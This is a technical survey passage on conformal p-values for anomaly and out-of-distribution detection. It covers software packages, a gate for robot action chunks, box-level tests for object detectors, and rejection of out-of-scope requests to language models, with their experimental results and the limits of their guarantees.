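The original form of conformal anomaly detection includes each new input in training, which gives an exact guarantee without splitting the data but requires retraining for every input. *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* (Liang, Sesia and Sun, 2022) proposes combining this idea with cross-validation as an alternative to splitting.

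Splitting is the better choice for a large image classifier, because training ten networks for cross-validation takes a lot of computation, while setting aside a few thousand unlabelled images usually does little harm. Cross-validation makes more sense with a few hundred examples and a detector that trains in seconds, provided an approximate limit on false alarms is acceptable.

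## Percentile scoring in software, robots and object detection

Hennhöfer and colleagues (2026) describe nonconform, a Python package that uses held-out calibration data to compute conformal p-values for existing anomaly detectors. It accepts detectors from the widely used libraries scikit-learn and PyOD, as well as custom ones. Some detectors give anomalies low scores and others give them high scores, so the package first converts all scores to one convention in which higher means more anomalous.

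### From a fitted detector to a list of anomalies

The basic workflow is to run `fit` and then `select`. `fit` splits the ID data, trains the detector on one part and stores its scores on the other. `select` computes a conformal p-value for every input in a new batch and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate (FDR). To limit the false alarm rate for single inputs instead, a user can request the p-values and compare them with a threshold. For a detector that is already trained, `calibrate` skips training and only scores a fresh ID sample.

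In the paper's main example, an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration examples was applied to the space shuttle data with an FDR limit of 20%. It detected 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false. This false discovery proportion comes from a single run, but it is close to the mean of 19.6% that Bates and colleagues found on the same data. The smallest possible p-value with 1,000 calibration examples is 1/1,001, so at this FDR limit the procedure flags either nothing or at least 0.5% of a batch.

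Further experiments on the shuttle data illustrate the package's other options. Over 20 random trials, the calibration-conditional adjustments lowered the FDR in the worst trials but also reduced detection. When Hennhöfer and colleagues artificially shifted the ID inputs, weighted p-values brought the FDR back under control. They present these results as demonstrations, all using one type of detector on one dataset.

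The package can't produce valid p-values with every detector. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn against using five PyOD detectors (COPOD, ECOD, LOCI, SOS and COF) because these detectors don't apply a fixed scoring function after training, so they score calibration data and new data by different rules.

The package also includes martingales for monitoring streams. The example code uses p-values from one fixed calibration set, so Ville's inequality does not limit the chance of a false alarm to 1% at the code's alarm level of 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for a similar plot and call its curves illustrative.

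### Threshold settings in other tools

In common anomaly-detection tools, the user sets a different number, the "contamination", which is the share of outliers in the data. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* then sets the threshold so that this share of the training examples counts as outliers. By default, it instead uses a cutoff of 0.5 (with the sign reversed) whatever the data. PyOD's *Tabular Detectors* describes the same contamination rule, also applied to the training scores.

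A contamination setting is a guess at the fraction of outliers in the training data, and the false alarm rate depends on its accuracy. Suppose a user sets it to 10% and every outlier scores higher than every ID example. If 10% of the training examples are outliers, the threshold falls between the two groups and there are almost no false alarms. If only 2% are outliers, the threshold also flags 8 of every 98 ID examples, or 8.2%. If there are no outliers, it flags 10% of the ID examples. The rate on new ID inputs will tend to be higher because the threshold comes from training scores.

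Seldon's Alibi Detect library comes closer to the conformal rule. According to its *Isolation Forest* page, users can infer a threshold from a batch of normal and outlier data if they know roughly what percentage is normal. *Source code for alibi_detect.od.isolationforest* shows that the function that infers the threshold takes an ordinary percentile of the batch's scores. If the user supplies only fresh ID examples and asks for the 95th percentile, the result differs from the conformal threshold only in lacking the "+1" correction. But the function can't check that the examples are fresh or ID.

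PyThresh, a toolkit designed to work with PyOD, finds a threshold from the scores, so the user doesn't have to guess the contamination rate. But a threshold chosen from a mixture of unlabelled ID and OOD scores has no guaranteed false alarm rate without assumptions about the two groups. With any of these tools that applies a fixed scoring function, the user can get the conformal guarantee by ignoring the built-in threshold and ranking each new score against the scores of a fresh ID sample.

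### A gate for robot actions

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal p-value to decide when to correct a robot. The robot's controller, which may be a large pretrained model or a program written by a language model, takes a camera image as input and proposes a chunk of ten consecutive movements. The paper's method, GLOVES, edits the chunk if it looks unlike an expert's and otherwise lets the robot execute it unchanged.

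The score comes from a flow model trained on expert demonstrations. For a given image, the model turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an expert-like chunk $a$ by moving it along a path that is approximately straight. A network $v$ gives the velocity along this path. If the path is straight and takes one unit of time, the velocity is $a - z$, so subtracting it from the chunk recovers the noise:

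$$\hat z = a - v(a, 1 \mid I), \qquad s = \lVert \hat z \rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the image. An expert's chunk should lead back to an ordinary noise vector. An unusual chunk tends to lead to a vector far from the origin, which gives a high score. (An unusual chunk that happens to lead back close to the origin would pass.) The experiments use a slightly more accurate reverse step with two network evaluations, which takes 0.36 milliseconds.

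GLOVES compares the score with stored scores from 500 expert chunks held out from training, and edits the chunk if the p-value is at most 0.005. This happens when at most one stored score is as high as the new one. If the scores are exchangeable, the marginal false alarm rate is 2/501, or 0.4%. With a threshold this small, the rate varies a lot between calibration sets. If the scores are independent, about 4% of sets give a rate above 1%.

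To measure detection, Sun and colleagues disturbed chunks in three simulated tasks: steering between pillars, placing a can and entering a code on a keypad. They tested 250 clean and 250 disturbed chunks for each task and type of disturbance. In the table, precision is the share of flagged chunks that were disturbed, and recall is the share of disturbed chunks that the gate flagged.

| Disturbance | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
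|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Repeating the previous chunk | 0.913 | 0.344 | 0.780 |
| Scaling the movements | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.988 |
| Constant offset in one direction | 0.994 | 0.756 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.975 | 0.758 | 0.938 |

The gate flagged 0.3% of clean chunks on average, which fits the theoretical 0.4%. The precision is high partly because half the test chunks were disturbed. If only 1% were disturbed, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 72%.

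Repeated chunks account for about two thirds of the misses. Sun and colleagues point out that repeating a movement can still suit the situation, so some of these misses may be harmless. The detection rate for constant offsets varied far more between tasks than the average suggests. The reported standard deviation of 0.416 is possible only if the gate caught nearly all offsets in two tasks and little more than a quarter in the third.

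Gating saves computation, since editing a chunk takes 150 to 200 milliseconds, and it had little effect on the robot's success. Compared with editing every chunk, gating changed the average success rate by between −1.7 and +3.9 percentage points, depending on the task and which of two editing methods was used. On a physical robot arm, one of these methods raised successful charger insertions from 18 out of 40 to 40 out of 40. This result supports only the editing, because Sun and colleagues report no gated version for the physical robot.

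### Whether robot states are exchangeable with calibration states

Successive robot states are not exchangeable, because each movement determines what the camera sees next, so a threshold set for a 0.5% false alarm rate could produce many more false alarms than intended. A demonstration of the can task lasts about 150 movements, or 15 chunks, so 500 calibration chunks could come from as few as 34 demonstrations. In the extreme case, where all chunks in a demonstration have the same score, the false alarm rate for a new demonstration would be 1/35, or 2.9%.

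The calibration chunks also come from an expert, while the gate checks another controller's proposals. The guarantee therefore covers new expert chunks in states like those in the demonstrations. A controller that performs the task well but in a different style may trigger edits at a rate far above 0.4%. Its mistakes can also take the robot into states that no expert visited, and every edit changes which states come next.

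The score is less sensitive to the choice of calibration states because an accurate flow model maps expert chunks back to standard normal noise for every image, so their scores have the same distribution in every state. Sun and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with eight classes of points. When they removed one class from the calibration data, the scores of new points from that class still overlapped with the calibration scores. However, the flow model had been trained on all eight classes, so the test doesn't show what happens in states missing from the training data. Even with an accurate flow model, successive chunks are still dependent.

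A team that wants a firmer guarantee could record successful runs of the controller it plans to monitor and calibrate on one random chunk from each. With a threshold of 0.005, which would require at least 199 runs, the chance of a false alarm on a random chunk from a new successful run would be at most 0.5%. In a run of 15 chunks, the chance of at least one false alarm could still be as high as 7.5%.

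### Testing boxes instead of images

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and assigns each box to one of its known classes. A street scene can contain ten ordinary cars and one unknown animal, so a single p-value for the image would not show which object to distrust. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) therefore computes a p-value for each box. In one of its examples, the detector labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but the giraffe's p-value is 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

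The calibration set then consists of boxes. Small boxes and boxes cut off by the edge of the image can have much higher scores than others, even when the object is known. Lee and colleagues therefore sort the boxes into eight groups, by four size levels and by whether the box touches the edge, and compare each box only with ID boxes from its own group. This is the Mondrian method with groups defined by box geometry instead of predicted class.

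The PLUM score averages the network's features inside the box and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre. The features come from the last stage before the layers specific to the known classes, since those layers may discard whatever distinguishes an unknown object. A straight line fitted within each group then removes any remaining trend with box size.

Lee and colleagues tested PLUM with a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, trained on everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) or driving scenes (BDD100K). The OOD objects came from two other image collections. The table compares ways of choosing the calibration boxes for the same distance. The AUROC column gives the average percentage over the two collections, and the false alarm columns give the lowest and highest rates among the eight groups at a threshold of 5%.

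| Calibration boxes | Photographs: AUROC | False alarms (%) | Driving: AUROC | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes together | 74.2 | 0.05–20.1 | 94.4 | 0.0–36.6 |
| Same size | 91.8 | 2.5–6.3 | 96.2 | 3.4–36.2 |
| Same size and edge contact | 91.8 | 0.8–7.4 | 95.9 | 2.6–5.3 |
| Same group, size trend removed (PLUM) | 93.0 | 0.8–7.5 | 96.3 | 2.6–5.8 |

When all boxes were pooled, one group of ordinary boxes in the driving scenes had a false alarm rate of 36.6%. Grouping by size alone did not fix this, because edge contact caused the problem. On the photographs, grouping also raised the AUROC by almost 18 points, since each box was compared only with similar boxes. PLUM had the highest AUROC among the compared methods that use no external model, but at a 5% false alarm rate it missed between 14% and 44% of OOD objects, depending on the datasets.

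Grouping can also discard useful evidence. With another detector, Deformable DETR, 2.7% of ID boxes in the driving data touched the edge, compared with about a third of OOD boxes. Edge contact was therefore a sign of an OOD object in this benchmark. PLUM is designed not to use this sign, and its AUROC was 94.4%, compared with 95.8% when all boxes shared one calibration set.

### What the guarantee for boxes covers

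The Mondrian guarantee requires a new ID box to be exchangeable with the calibration boxes in its group. Lee and colleagues take their calibration boxes from images on which the detector was trained, so they can't assume this. They prove a second bound that holds for any calibration boxes. For one group, let $H_n(t)$ be the share of the $n$ calibration scores above $t$, and let $G(t)$ be the probability that a new ID box scores above $t$. Then

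$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \delta, \qquad \delta = \sup_t \big(G(t) - H_n(t)\big),$$

where $t$ ranges over the high scores that can serve as thresholds. A flagged box scores above the calibration score of rank $\ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, counted from the top. Fewer than $\ell$ calibration scores lie above that one, which is a share of at most $\alpha$. The false alarm rate is the corresponding probability for new boxes, so it can exceed $\alpha$ only by the gap between the two.

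The bound is useful only if someone measures $\delta$ on fresh ID data. On validation images, the largest $\delta$ in any group was 3.0 percentage points for the photographs and 5.2 for the driving scenes. With one calibration set for all boxes, the largest values were 27.0 and 49.1. Training data usually causes excess false alarms, but across both detectors and three thresholds, no group had more than exchangeable calibration boxes could plausibly produce, and 23 of 93 measurements were lower than expected. A network that fits its training images more closely could behave differently.

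Some groups are too small for the detector to flag any box at a threshold of 1%, however strange the object. In the driving data, the largest size level had only 68 calibration boxes away from the edge and 97 at the edge. Boxes of this size fill much of the image, and a driver would care about many of them.

The guarantee also applies to one box at a time. In an image with 20 ID boxes, a 5% threshold allows one false alarm on average. The chance of at least one would be 64% if the boxes were independent, but boxes from the same image share its lighting and style. Lee and colleagues do not address this dependence and suggest multiple testing within an image as future work.

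The high AUROCs don't come only from recognising unknown objects. Lee and colleagues also scored background boxes with no detected object. An ideal score would not distinguish the backgrounds of ID and OOD images, so its AUROC would be 50%. PLUM's AUROC was 73.5% for one pair of datasets, so it had partly learned to distinguish the datasets themselves.

### Requests to language models

A company's chatbot may need to turn away requests that it was not built to handle. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rejects such requests before the language model writes an answer, using a score computed from the model's internal representation of the request at one layer. The main score comes from a linear classifier trained on supported requests and a sample of unsupported ones, so it needs some OOD data. The rejection threshold is set using only held-out supported requests.

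They also tried other scores on the same layer, including the Mahalanobis distance. The table shows each score's AUROC and the share of test requests it rejected.

| Supported data | Test data | Linear: AUROC | Linear: rejected | Mahalanobis: AUROC | Mahalanobis: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation sentences | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic task | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
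| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
| 38 types of banking request | Paraphrases of supported requests | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

The last row gives the false alarm rate, which was low for both scores. In the newsgroup row, the Mahalanobis distance ranked inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but none of the OOD inputs passed the threshold for rejection. The linear score had a lower AUROC but rejected 40% of them.

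Calibrating on a narrow sample can lead a gate to reject valid requests. The Mahalanobis gate rejected all of the paraphrases, which were supported requests that another language model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the reworded requests were not exchangeable with the calibration requests, but the rejections would still be false alarms for the customers.

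Li and colleagues add a sequential test that certifies when a stream is being rejected more often than ordinary requests would be. The proof holds only if the gate's false alarm rate is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target and $M$ is the number of calibration requests. The conformal guarantee ensures this only on average over calibration sets. With $M$ = 1,000 and a target of 5%, the true rate is above this limit for about four in ten calibration sets, so the proof doesn't apply to them. The test rarely raised a false alarm in the experiments, but a team should lower its threshold or audit the gate on fresh requests before relying on the certificate.

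The same approach can check a language model's answers for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses calibration prompts that don't lead to hallucinations and combines several scores with ranked thresholds. This calibration set takes more work to build than a set of ordinary inputs, because someone has to confirm that the answers contain no hallucinations.

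### Medicine, industry and evidence from deployed systems

The best-supported language-model example in medicine is Gupta and colleagues' test of two specialised models, one for eye care and one for mental health. With the eye-care model, the AUROC was 0.83 for questions about COVID-19 and 0.91 for general medical questions. With the mental health model, it was 0.95 and 0.96, respectively. The method is slow for live use because one question can require more than a dozen altered answers. It also treats a question as in-distribution by default if no layer produces a p-value, which happened for 3% of the eye-care model's questions.

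For medical images, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, use percentiles during training. They create artificial outliers whose scores lie between the 95th and 99th percentiles of a calibration set, and train the network to separate these from ID examples. Because the network learns from that calibration set, they use a second one to compute p-values after training. They call their p-value results, on retinal photographs and coloured digits, preliminary.

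None of these studies measured false alarms in a running service, hospital or factory. Li and colleagues tested archived requests in shuffled order and note that real traffic may change over time or react to the gate. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which controls false positives when a language model filters phishing and spam, used only public email collections and no customer data. The shuttle readings, a benchmark from 1993, are the closest example here to industrial monitoring. Companies may well use such thresholds without publishing the results. The availability of software like nonconform doesn't show how often companies use them or whether false alarm rates stay at the intended level in practice.
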